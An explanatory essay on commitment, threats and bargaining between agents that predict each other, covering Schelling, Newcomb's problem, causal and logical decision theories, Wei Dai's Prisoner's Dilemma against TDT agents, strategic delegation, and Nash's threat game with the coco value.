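# Choosing a decision algorithm before the game: commitment, threats and bargaining between agents who predict each other

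## What it means to choose a decision algorithm before a game

Accounts of rational choice usually start when an agent faces its options and asks which is best. But if other agents can predict it, they will already have adjusted to what they expect, so the agent's way of deciding has effects before it decides anything. For example, a shopkeeper who always pays protection money will hear from racketeers more often than one who never pays. The first question is therefore which procedure the agent should use to decide.

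A decision algorithm is a procedure that turns what an agent knows into what the agent does. People can choose one for themselves, by forming a habit or restricting their own later options, or for someone else, as when a board instructs a negotiator or a programmer writes a bidding program. Economists and strategists came to the subject through bargaining and nuclear deterrence, while philosophers came to it through a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes.

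### Games, equilibria and a missing steering wheel

A game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants that outcome, all things considered. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) focuses on games of strategy, where each player's best choice depends on what the others do. A best response is the option that gives a player the highest payoff, given the others' choices. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which every player's choice is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and the definition does not determine which one the players will reach.

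Chicken is the standard example. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the table, driver A's payoff comes first.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In two of the game's equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each goes straight with probability 1/10 and has an expected payoff of −0.1. A would like the equilibrium in which B swerves, and can say so, but B has little reason to listen, because A does better by swerving if B goes straight.

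Now suppose that A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B watches. Only the bottom row of the table remains, so B gets −1 by swerving or −10 by driving straight. B swerves, and A gets the best payoff in the game by giving up an option.

Schelling calls a step of this kind a commitment, and says its essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants it for $16,000. Simply announcing $16,000 as his limit will not persuade a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,500 would now cost him $21,500 in all, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

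The seller has to learn of the bet and understand it, or the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The bet also has to stay in force. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The seller may also have made a binding commitment first, or at the same moment, in which case both may be stuck with incompatible positions.

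### Acts and policies, before and after

Throwing away the wheel fixes a single act. Many commitments instead fix a reply, and describing them requires the idea of a policy, which is a plan that specifies an act for every situation the agent might meet. A policy can be pictured as a giant lookup table with one entry for every input the agent could receive, an image from the discussion prompted by Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which was written about artificial agents. An act is one entry in the table, and a decision algorithm is whatever produces the entries.

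A threat only makes sense as part of the whole table of what an agent would do in each situation. In Schelling's usage, a person who threatens declares that he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. (If he would want to do it anyway, Schelling suggests calling it a warning.) When a threat succeeds, it is never carried out, so somebody who recorded only the acts would see one party give way for no visible reason.

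Schelling shows the same thing with a small game in which Row can hire an agent to reply in Row's place. Column first chooses I or II, then Row or the agent replies with i or ii. Each cell gives the payoffs to Row, Column and the agent.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply i** | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| **Reply ii** | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

If Row keeps the right to reply, it will answer I with i and II with ii, because those replies pay Row more. Column foresees this and plays II, which pays Column 5 instead of 3 and leaves Row with 1. But the agent prefers i whatever Column does. Once Row has irrevocably handed the reply to the agent, II would pay Column only 2, so Column plays I for 3 and Row gets 5. Even if Row had to pay the agent's 2 out of its own winnings, it would keep 3. The agent is valuable because it would answer II with i even though that is bad for Row,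 which deters Column from playing II. Schelling concludes more generally that it can be rational to choose irrational partners or agents.

Judged ex ante, before the game, handing over the reply is plainly good for Row. Judged ex post, after Column has somehow played II anyway, Row would want control of the reply back. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) defines the ex ante perspective by the question "what would the agent have wanted to commit to doing" at an earlier and possibly hypothetical time. Commitment matters only where the two judgements differ, because an agent that would want to carry out its plan at every point has no need to bind itself.

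### The timetable

Games between agents who predict each other run in three stages.

1. **Algorithms.** Each agent, or whoever builds or instructs it, settles which decision algorithm will play.
2. **Prediction.** The algorithms learn about each other, or work out what the others will do.
3. **Moves.** The algorithms act, and the payoffs follow.

In Chicken, A's first stage ends when A throws the steering wheel out of the car. In the second stage, B sees A do this, and in the third, they drive. Small changes at any stage can reverse the result.

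At the first stage, it matters whether the parties choose in ignorance of each other or one chooses after seeing the other's algorithm. It also matters who chooses, because a maker may want things that the agent playing the game does not. At the second stage, one party may know about the other's algorithm, or each may know about the other's. They may have read the whole program, or they may be guessing from its record and be right four times in five. At the third stage, the parties may move simultaneously or in order. It also matters whether anyone can still revise their algorithm, because until they no longer can, the first stage is not finished. For example, a driver with a spare steering wheel under the seat can still choose to steer.

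Cooper and colleagues formalize a version of this order. The agent first chooses a policy, π₀. A dependence function, F(π₀), then gives the policies of other parts of the world, which they call dependants, such as a predictor or a psychological twin. Actions occur only after that. This is an order of dependence and need not match the order in time, since F takes the agent's policy as its input even if the predictor acted last week. The agent moves logically first, in the sense that the other side takes the agent's choice as given when it reasons.

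### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem isolates the second stage. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy, who has since left, has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

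Nozick saw two lines of reasoning that each look sound, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates them. If an agent takes one box, the predictor most likely foresaw this and filled it. But the money is already either in place or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way.

Agents who take one box get $990,000 on average, and agents who take both get $11,000. Cooper and colleagues work through a predictor who is right only 75% of the time, and the averages are then $750,000 and $251,000. With these prizes, one-boxers get more on average as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

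Newcomb's problem depends on exact timing. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) requires that the agent have ample time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes, because earlier deliberation might influence the prediction. The moment when the predictor's evidence was fixed also matters. Cooper and colleagues note that if she predicts from the agent's DNA at birth, any later commitment comes too late to cause her to fill the box.

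### Four decision theories

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the theory is distinctive in counting only outcomes' causal dependence on the act, not merely evidential links. In Newcomb's problem, if the opaque box is full with probability q, taking only that box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Since the agent's choice can't change q, a CDT agent takes both.

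The logical decision theories share a rule, given on the Alignment Forum's page *Newcomb's Problem*: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." The rule refers to the algorithm because it runs in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other.

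Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) adds a logical fact, the output of the agent's algorithm, to her causal picture of the world. This output influences both the prediction and the act, so the agent prefers that it be "one box".

Updateless decision theory (UDT) developed from Dai's post. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best from its starting beliefs, whatever it has learned since. In Newcomb's problem, this also means taking one box. UDT differs from TDT when the agent has already seen something that an ordinary reasoner would take into account.

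In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best result. The theory distinguishes prediction from mere correlation. In one example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An FDT agent who enjoys smoking will smoke, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning. She still takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has modeled her reasoning.

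Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. A game can be built to reward anything, even choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how she decides. Their answer has some force, but it hardly settles which act is rational once the boxes are in place.

That disagreement matters less than one might expect when choosing an algorithm before the game. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent who could bind herself to taking one box before the prediction would gladly do so, because binding herself then would cause the opaque box to be full. Both camps would therefore choose a one-boxing algorithm in advance. They disagree about what an agent should do if she is already facing the boxes and has not bound herself.

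A CDT agent can also end up taking one box unaided. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, and she cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if the two are equally likely, taking one box is better than taking both by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. They extend the idea well beyond literal simulations, but their methods need the other parties' behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's policy, so a predictor who reacts abruptly to a tiny change in probabilities can make them fail.

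### Bargaining without a signal

Schelling's bargainers have to bind themselves and get the other side to see that they are bound. If the other side can predict them accurately, they don't need to do the second. Suppose one driver in a game of chicken has an algorithm that always goes straight, and the other driver can work out what that algorithm does. The second driver swerves, even though the first has not thrown out the steering wheel or announced anything. Bluffing does not help, because the prediction depends on what the algorithm would do, not on what its owner says about it.

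Schelling had already noticed that players in this position want others to know their strategy. A leaked strategy puts a player at a disadvantage in a game of pure conflict, such as two-player poker, but when interests partly coincide, there is an advantage in having "a mode of behavior that the other party will take for granted". He was thinking of reputations, contracts and burned bridges, which all require some public act. When players can predict an agent from its algorithm, the agent gains the same credibility without such an act.

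Prediction can substitute for a public commitment only if it is accurate enough, and the accuracy required rises with the damage a crash would do. Suppose B reads A's algorithm correctly with probability *a*, assumes the reading is right, and plays the best response to it. An algorithm that always goes straight earns 1 when B reads it correctly and −10 when B does not, which averages 11*a* − 10. An algorithm that always swerves averages −*a*. Going straight is therefore better for A when *a* exceeds 5/6. If the payoff from a crash were −1,000 instead of −10, B's readings would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

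Bargaining is acausal when the parties influence each other only through their predictions of each other, with no signal passing between them. The word is slightly misleading, because B's knowledge of A's algorithm has ordinary causes, such as a copy of the program or long study of agents like A, though A's present deliberation has no causal path to B's choice. Two agents who will never meet or exchange a message can reach an agreement this way if each knows enough about how the other decides. But when both are predicting, each wants the other to take its own choice as given, and the timing of their choices no longer determines which of them moved first.

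## Submitting a player to a Prisoner's Dilemma against predictors

In August 2009, Wei Dai described a game in which TDT agents earn less than a CDT agent. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In Dai's version, the first player's payoff comes first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
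| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays 1 more whatever the other player does, but two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would get 5.

The host is Omega, the usual name in these puzzles for a predictor who is almost never wrong. Omega has built two AIs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. One cares only about paperclips and the other only about staples, so neither values what the other gains. A human who knows how these AIs work designs a third AI and submits it as a player. Omega's AIs read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three players at random for a single game, and neither learns which opponent it faces.

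Suppose the submitter sends a CDT agent. It will defect, since its choice has no effect on its opponent's. A TDT agent drawn to play has a 1/2 chance of facing the CDT agent and a 1/2 chance of facing the other TDT agent, which runs the same algorithm on the same information and so will make the same choice. Cooperating is therefore worth 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5, while defecting is worth 1, because either opponent would also defect. So the TDT agents cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 6 whenever it plays. If the submitter had sent a TDT agent, all three would have cooperated and it would have got 5.

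Yudkowsky claimed that TDT is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent running it would not want to switch to another algorithm, at least where payoffs depend only on what the agent decides. Dai's submitter should send a CDT agent even if the submitter follows TDT. Omega's agents read the code, so the choice of submission causes their response in the ordinary way, and TDT and CDT evaluate that choice in the same way.

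Submitting a CDT agent gains the submitter an extra 1 but lowers every TDT agent's average from 5 to 2.5 per game. This gain depends on the blind draw. If the TDT agents could recognise their opponent, they would cooperate with each other and defect against the CDT agent, which would get 1. The submitter would then do better to send a TDT agent.

### A population of both kinds

The same reasoning works for a large population in which a share *p* of the players run TDT, the rest run CDT, and pairing is blind. A TDT player expects 5*p* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates when 5*p* exceeds 1, or when more than a fifth of its possible opponents run TDT. A CDT player then gets 6 from each TDT opponent and 1 from each CDT opponent, which averages 6*p* + (1 − *p*) = 5*p* + 1. That is exactly 1 more than a TDT player gets, whatever the value of *p*. (The gap is constant only because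 defecting happens to gain 1 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. With other payoffs it would vary with *p*.)

If players multiply in proportion to what they earn, the CDT share grows and the population's average payoff, 1 + 4*p*, falls from 5 towards 1.8. Once the TDT share drops to a fifth, the TDT players stop cooperating and everybody gets 1. The CDT players then lose the advantage they gained from that cooperation, so they need not drive the TDT players to extinction.

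This is a bad result for TDT, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that the population plays only blind Prisoner's Dilemmas. If its members sometimes faced Newcomb's problem too, the CDT players would lose far more on it than they gain from the Prisoner's Dilemmas. The second is that the TDT players consider only the payoff of the current game. If they expected a growing CDT population to take over, they would have a reason to start defecting while they were still a majority, which would reduce everyone's payoff to 1 and remove the CDT players' advantage.

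### Deterring the submission

Yudkowsky asked Dai in reply what would happen if the TDT agents defected whenever someone submitted a CDT agent, to give submitters a reason to send a TDT agent instead. A submitter who expects this gets 1 by sending a CDT agent and 5 by sending a TDT agent. Dai accepted that the game then has at least two equilibria. In one, the submitter sends a CDT agent and the TDT agents don't punish it. In the other, they would punish a CDT agent, so the submitter doesn't send one. Dai asked how anyone was supposed to choose between them.

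The policy is a threat in Schelling's sense, because carrying it out hurts the agents who made it. Once a CDT agent is in the game, Omega's agents get 2.5 per game if they cooperate anyway and 1 if they defect, so they lose 1.5 each time they punish. If the threat works, they get 5. If a submitter who knows about the threat gives in with probability *q*, each of Omega's agents can expect 5*q* + (1 − *q*) per game from making it. This is more than the 2.5 they would get by always cooperating when *q* is above 3/8.

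TDT agents probably could not follow this policy. An agent that has read the submitted code and takes it as given will compare 2.5 with 1 and cooperate. An updateless agent would have less trouble, since punishing may well have looked like the best plan before it read the code. Yudkowsky listed the question of who acts first in such negotiations as an open problem.

Dai tried to rule out the threat by changing the rules. In his new version, Omega writes the two TDT agents after receiving the submission and builds the submission's code into their starting beliefs, so that they know nothing about a submitter. Yudkowsky answered that the agents could still work out that somebody had entered a player that was bound to defect, and that this person's choice was the real defection. Dai agreed that the change had made his example less convincing.

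Another participant in the discussion proposed a case with no submitter. Two parallel universes are each full of TDT agents who play blind Prisoner's Dilemmas with their neighbours. Alice is born in one and grows up running TDT like everyone else, while Bob is born in the other with a random mutation that makes him run CDT. Bob will have a more comfortable life than Alice, and his neighbours can't do much about it, since incentives don't affect random mutations. In the terms above, *q* is zero and the threat only costs the neighbours money.

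So Yudkowsky's reply works against a designer who reasons about how the opponents will respond, as long as the opponents can stick to the threat. It fails against a process that produces CDT players without that reasoning.

### Turning oneself into a CDT agent

In another version, the human plays in person instead of submitting a player, and can rewrite their own decision algorithm. Omega's agents read the player's code and move first, still without knowing whether they face the player or each other. The player sees the opponent's move before choosing. Dai argued that a player who starts with TDT would switch to CDT before the game, because Omega's agents would then cooperate and the player could collect 6.

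Yudkowsky objected that a TDT agent should never rewrite itself this way. If switching to CDT and then defecting is a good plan, the agent ought to see that and defect without switching. Dai answered that switching hides the fact that the player started with TDT. Omega's agents read the code, so they can identify a TDT player who plans to defect and punish it specifically, but they can't distinguish a TDT player who has switched to CDT from a player who always used CDT. And if everyone knows that Omega mostly invites players who started with CDT, a threat to punish all CDT players is hard to believe.

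Vladimir Nesov pointed out that even if a player looks like a born CDT agent, others can still infer that the look is probably a trick. The disguise becomes less useful as more players adopt it, so only a limited share of players can use it successfully. In Dai's game, Omega's agents do better to punish apparent CDT players once more than 3/8 of them are TDT players in disguise who would drop it if CDT were punished. If a fifth are in disguise, punishing earns Omega's agents an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so they do better to tolerate everyone and get 2.5. If half are in disguise, punishing earns 3 and tolerance still earns 2.5. The disguise then stops working, and the born CDT players get 1 instead of the 6 they got before.

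The shortage appears even without disguises if all three players have human submitters. Suppose that each chooses between TDT and CDT, and that the players then read each other's code and play under the same blind draw. A submitter's average payoff per game is:

| The other two submissions | Send a TDT agent | Send a CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both TDT | 5 | 6 |
| One TDT, one CDT | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both CDT | 1 | 1 |

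Sending a CDT agent is the best choice for one submitter, provided the other two send TDT agents. If a second submitter also sends a CDT agent, the remaining TDT agent has nobody to cooperate with and defects, so everyone gets 1. The choice of algorithm therefore resembles Chicken, because each submitter wants to be the only one who sends a CDT agent. In Dai's original game, the submitter has that position from the start, because Omega has already fixed the other two players.

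Yudkowsky raised a related worry that real designers are rarely the only people deciding what to build, and that others who see the same arguments will tend to reach the same conclusion. If the three submitters in the table reason so alike that they must all make the same choice, they are choosing between 5 each and 1 each.

### A piece of cardboard marked D

In one reply, Yudkowsky compares the submitted agent to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. TDT agents may keep cooperating if their chance of facing the cardboard is small enough (below 4/5, with these payoffs), and the cardboard then gets a higher payoff than they do. But nobody would conclude that the cardboard is more rational.

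He was careful not to push this too far, because it can be used against him. A piece of cardboard that reads "take only the opaque box" does better in Newcomb's problem than a CDT agent, and defenders of TDT usually count that against CDT. He responded by asking who wrote the card. A card with no author does go logically first, since nothing anyone else might do could have changed what is written on it, but it makes the same move in every game it enters. If a submitter wrote "D" on the card because they expected TDT agents to cooperate with it, the choice already depended on the opponents' response, so treating the card as if it came first begs the question.

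This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Dai's game proves that CDT agents are cleverer, since any player that always defects would have earned the same 6. It helps the submitter less, because the submitter wants the player that will earn the most, not the most rational one. Who wrote the card matters to the submitter only if the opponents respond to that, so this reply depends on the same threat as the previous one.

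### Who moves first when both can simulate

Dai accepted that clock time could not settle who goes first among agents like these, and suggested ordering them by which can simulate the other. Suppose that A has B's source code and enough computing power to work out what B will do, while B cannot do the same to A. A must then take B's choice as given, while B can treat A's choice as depending on B's. On this proposal, B moves logically before A.

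Strangely, an agent can therefore do better by having less computing power than its opponent. In Chicken, a driver who can't simulate anyone goes straight, and the more powerful driver works this out and swerves. Yudkowsky thought such a result was a sign of a faulty theory, because a rational agent with more computing power can always use less of it. Dai doubted that a TDT agent could do this. Its opponent might mirror its decision and hold back too, or might distrust an agent it could not simulate.

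Moving second can also be an advantage, as other participants noticed. A general benefits from knowing the enemy's plan, and a seller who is unsure of the market price may prefer to hear the buyer's offer first. The clearest case is rock-paper-scissors, where a player who can simulate the other wins every time. Dai suggested that two programs with equal computing power and no source of random numbers could each spend almost all their time repeatedly scrambling a number by a method with no known shortcut, then choose a move from the result. Neither would have enough time left to repeat the other's calculation and respond to it.

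Dai also found a case where simulation leaves both players worse off. Two similar agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to calculate the first one's move exactly. While the second agent is still uncertain about that move, it can regard the two decisions as linked and so cooperate. Once it has calculated the move, it can no longer regard them as linked, and it defects. If the first agent can foresee this, it will defect as well, so both get 1 instead of 5. Nesov asked why the second agent would calculate the move if doing so leaves it worse off. Dai replied that in his version of UDT it has no choice, because the agent cannot optimise the part of itself that does the mathematics.

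*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes the order of moves without reference to computing power. A UDT agent decides logically "before" any agent that reacts to what it has learned, so in a game like Chicken it can bully such agents or commit to ignoring bullies. But two UDT agents have to decide at the same time, so neither can treat the other as the one who reacts. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion in 2009, when he took the fact that both sides want to go first as a strong sign that neither will.

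### The "stupid winner" problem

Dai called the pattern in these examples the problem of "stupid winners". A CDT agent, a marked card or an underpowered computer takes the larger payoff, and the TDT agent gets less because it understands more about how its own decision is connected to others. Dai wondered if he was in the same position as a two-boxer who asks why foolish one-boxers keep getting rich. Yudkowsky replied that he was not yet convinced that TDT leads to stupid winners.

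Seven years later, Yudkowsky (2016) returned to a larger version in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample to LDT*, with 99 agents who follow a logical decision theory (LDT) and one CDT agent. To make the comparison fair, he had each contestant face the same 98 LDT opponents. With Dai's payoffs, an LDT contestant would collect 98 × 5 = 490 and a CDT contestant 98 × 6 = 588.

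One of Yudkowsky's two replies imagines a slightly different agent, LDT-Prime, which does not regard its decision as linked to those of the other LDT agents. It also defects and gets 588, and it does well in Newcomb's problem too, so the advantage can't come from anything special about CDT. That seems right, but it is hard to see why LDT-Prime is entitled to treat its decision as independent. If every small group of agents with unusual code reasons this way, together they form one large group whose decisions are linked, as Yudkowsky warned in 2009. And if a small difference in code is enough to break the link, LDT agents written by different people would have little reason to cooperate with each other.

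His other reply is that the tournament is unfair. Suppose a $20 bill is lying in the street, and two days ago Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up the bill. An LDT agent leaves the bill alone, while a CDT agent takes it and criticizes the LDT agent for passing up money that anyone could have had. Yudkowsky argues that the two agents faced different consequences for the same act, and that an LDT agent is in a very similar position when it meets 98 opponents that will mirror its move but no other agent's.

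The comparison is a little strained, since Omega deliberately punishes one algorithm, while the tournament only puts many agents with the same algorithm in one place. Yudkowsky largely concedes this, writing that the tournament does seem natural or realistic in some sense. He adds that even the orphanage example seems enough to refute the general claim that LDT agents do better on every problem that is fair to CDT agents, and on other problems too.

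Jaime Sevilla Molina, in a comment on Yudkowsky's article, questions whether the LDT agents have lost anything. If one of them defected, they all would, and with Dai's payoffs each would get 98 instead of 490. The CDT agent scores higher because it is in a better position, but the LDT agents are making the best choice available in theirs.

The difficulty goes away if the players all want the same thing. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* points out that in any game where all players have the same utility function, everyone using UDT is an equilibrium and gives them the highest expected utility they could get. The result does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players value the same outcome differently. If the payoffs in Dai's game had been paperclips, and all three players had wanted to maximize the total number of paperclips, nobody would have submitted a CDT agent, because it would have raised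 its own count from 5 to 6 but lowered the pair's total from 10 to 6.

### Sending someone else to play

Economists had studied a version of Dai's first stage more than twenty years earlier, under the name "strategic delegation". Schelling's Row gained by letting an agent with different preferences reply for it. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied the idea to firms in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). In their model, an owner who wants profit can pay the manager partly on sales, and the rival firm's manager knows about the contract.

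Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of $120 minus their combined output, and each unit costs $30 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 30 units and earns $900. Now suppose one firm's owner rewards sales so heavily that the manager will produce 45 units. The rival's best response is to cut output to 22.5, so the first firm's profit rises to $1,012.50 while the rival's falls to $506.25. But the rival's owner can write the same sort of contract. When both owners choose their contracts with this in mind, each firm makes 36 units and earns only $648.

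The manager earns the owner more money by wanting something other than the owner's profit, much as the CDT agent earns the submitter more money by lacking the TDT agents' reasons to cooperate. In both cases the gain shrinks or disappears when every owner or submitter does the same. How the manager's goal should differ from profit depends on the game. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices for similar but not identical products, owners do better to discourage sales, because a manager who keeps prices high induces the rival to keep them high as well.

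The owner gains only if the rival sees the contract. If the contract is secret, the rival still produces 30 units. The owner's most profitable response is also 30 units, so the owner has no reason to hire anyone who would produce more.

Dai's submission would get its 6 even if nobody had read its code. Whatever the submission does, each of Omega's agents earns 1.5 more on average by cooperating than by defecting, because it has a 1/2 chance of facing its twin. The submitter might even prefer to keep the code hidden, since Omega's agents can't carry out a threat against CDT players if they don't know they are facing one.

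Openness can also help everyone. Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in *Observable Contracts* (1991) that two principals who can see each other's contracts can use them to support cooperative outcomes that they could not reach by playing the game themselves. Similarly, Omega's agents can deter a CDT submission only because they read the code, and if this works, all three players get 5.

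## Nash's bargaining game in which threats are chosen first

The owners in Fershtman and Judd's model gain by changing how their firms behave in the market. A bargainer can also gain by changing what happens if there is no deal. Suppose player 1 can either leave player 2 alone, which gives each of them 5, or harm him, which gives her 3 and him −7. She has no reason to harm him for its own sake. But if she can commit to harming him unless they agree, he will give something up to avoid it.

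How much he pays depends on how the two divide the gains from agreeing. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) combines a rule for dividing gains with an earlier stage in which the players choose their threats.

### Splitting the gains over a fixed fallback

John Nash, who also devised the Nash equilibrium, had first studied bargaining with a fixed disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement. His rule, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution, picks the possible agreement (u₁, u₂) with the largest product

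(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

counting only agreements that leave neither party below the disagreement point. If two people are dividing $10 and get nothing without a deal, they should take $5 each. If the first would have $2 anyway, the rule gives her $6 and him $4.

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. No other possible agreement can be better for both players than the one chosen. Players in identical positions must get the same payoff. The outcome must not change if a player's payoffs are measured in different units, or if agreements the players would not have chosen are removed. These conditions sound more like instructions to an arbitrator than a description of two people haggling, so Nash also derived the rule from a model of the negotiation itself. He had already described both derivations in a 1950 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*.

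If payoffs are in money and the players can pay each other, the rule splits the gain from agreement equally. Let M be the highest total they can reach together. Player 1 then gets d₁ plus half the gain, which equals (M + d₁ − d₂)/2.

### Choosing the fallback

Nash's 1953 negotiation has four steps.

1. Each player chooses a threat, which is what that player must do if there is no agreement.
2. The players tell each other their threats.
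3. Each makes a demand without knowing the other's.
4. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both carry out their threats.

The third step, taken alone, has many equilibria, because any division that uses the whole total is stable once both players expect it. Nash chose among them by adding slight uncertainty about which demands are compatible. As that uncertainty shrinks, the equilibrium approaches his bargaining solution.

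A player choosing a threat can therefore work out what it will do to the final division. M doesn't depend on the threats, so player 1 wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible, and player 2 wants it to be as small as possible. That makes the first step a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Every finite game of this kind has a value V, the average that player 1 can guarantee herself and that player 2 can hold her to. The agreed payoffs are

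player 1: M/2 + V/2  player 2: M/2 − V/2.

In the opening example, player 2 has no moves of his own. The difference in payoffs is 0 if player 1 leaves him alone and 10 if she harms him, so she threatens harm and V is 10. M is also 10, so she gets 10 and he gets 0. Splitting the gain gives the same result. The threatened outcome is worth 3 − 7 = −4 in total, an agreement adds 14, and each gets 7 more than the threat would leave them. He pays her 5 and she leaves him alone. The commitment moves the division from (5, 5) to (10, 0).

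In general, if carrying out a threat would leave her *c* worse off and him *h* worse off, making the threat raises her share by (*h* − *c*)/2. Here that is (12 − 2)/2 = 5. Only the difference matters, so a threat that would leave her 1,000 worse off and him 1,010 worse off also raises her share by 5. Probably few people would give in to that threat, because they wouldn't believe she would carry it out.

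### What the threat depends on

Nash stated that something must compel player 1 to carry out her threat, since she would rather have 5 than 3. Player 2 must also learn of the threat, or predict it, before he makes his demand. Nash also assumed that the players can enforce agreements, since otherwise player 2 could promise player 1 the 5 and then keep it.

The game also assumes that player 2 can choose what he will do if talks fail but can't commit to making them fail. Once player 1 has made her threat, he gets 0 from the deal and −7 without it, so he accepts.

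Suppose he had already committed to refusing every deal with anyone who threatens him, and she knows it. Threatening him now leads to harm and gives her 3, while leaving him alone gives her 5, so she leaves him alone and both keep their 5. If she thinks he will hold firm only with probability *r*, the threat is worth 3*r* + 10(1 − *r*) to her, which is more than 5 when *r* is below 5/7. To deter her, he therefore has to be fairly reliable and has to commit first. A policy of refusing threats is as much a commitment as the threat is, but Nash's four steps do not include it.

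### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, made Nash's result into a formula that an arbitrator can apply to any two-person game with side payments. If A and B are the two players' payoffs, every such game is the sum of two simpler ones:

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is found by splitting a two-player game into two games. In the first, the players always get the same amount, so they have no conflict. The second is zero-sum. The coco value is the best result in the first game plus the value of the second. Kalai and Kalai point out that Nash, Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten, and Kalai with Robert Rosenthal had proposed solutions that look different but all agree with this formula when players can pay each other and have no private information. *Cooperative strategic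 games* (2021) extends the approach to more than two players and credits Nash with the key idea.

Their main example has two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Seller 1 makes $1 per hot dog and seller 2 makes $2.

| | Seller 2 at the airport | Seller 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
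| **Seller 1 at the airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **Seller 1 at the beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

The sellers make the most together, $240, if seller 1 takes the airport and seller 2 takes the beach. An equal split would give each of them $120. In the zero-sum game, both go to the beach, where seller 1 makes $50 less than seller 2, so half of that difference, $25, moves from her share to his. The coco value is therefore $95 for seller 1 and $145 for seller 2, who pays her $55 to stay at the airport.

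Each seller earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so these are only warnings in Schelling's sense, but the formula treats player 1's threat of harm the same way. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that parties who expect to settle by the coco value have a reason to keep inventing worse ways to hurt each other, even though they would never need to use them. An option that costs its owner nothing, and that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, is worth a payment of $500.

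### The condition that has to go

It isn't easy to replace the coco value with something kinder, because Kalai and Kalai proved that it is the only value that meets six conditions, five of which are enough when nobody has private information:

- The players reach the highest possible total.
- Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value.
- Taking away one of a player's actions never raises that player's value.
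- A player who comes out ahead in every outcome gets at least as much as the other.
- Removing an action that only duplicates a mixture of others changes nothing.

The sixth is that less information never raises a player's value. This is hard to reconcile with Dai's cases, in which the less powerful computer did better.

Diffractor's target is the third condition, about taking away actions, because a driver in Chicken can do better without a steering wheel.

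This is not possible under the coco value. If the payoffs in the earlier Chicken table are money, the coco value is 0 for each player when both have steering wheels. If A has no steering wheel, B can swerve, which leaves A ahead by 2, or threaten to crash, which would leave both at −10, with neither ahead. The threat reduces V to 0, so the coco value is still 0 for each player, and A has to pay B 1 for swerving.

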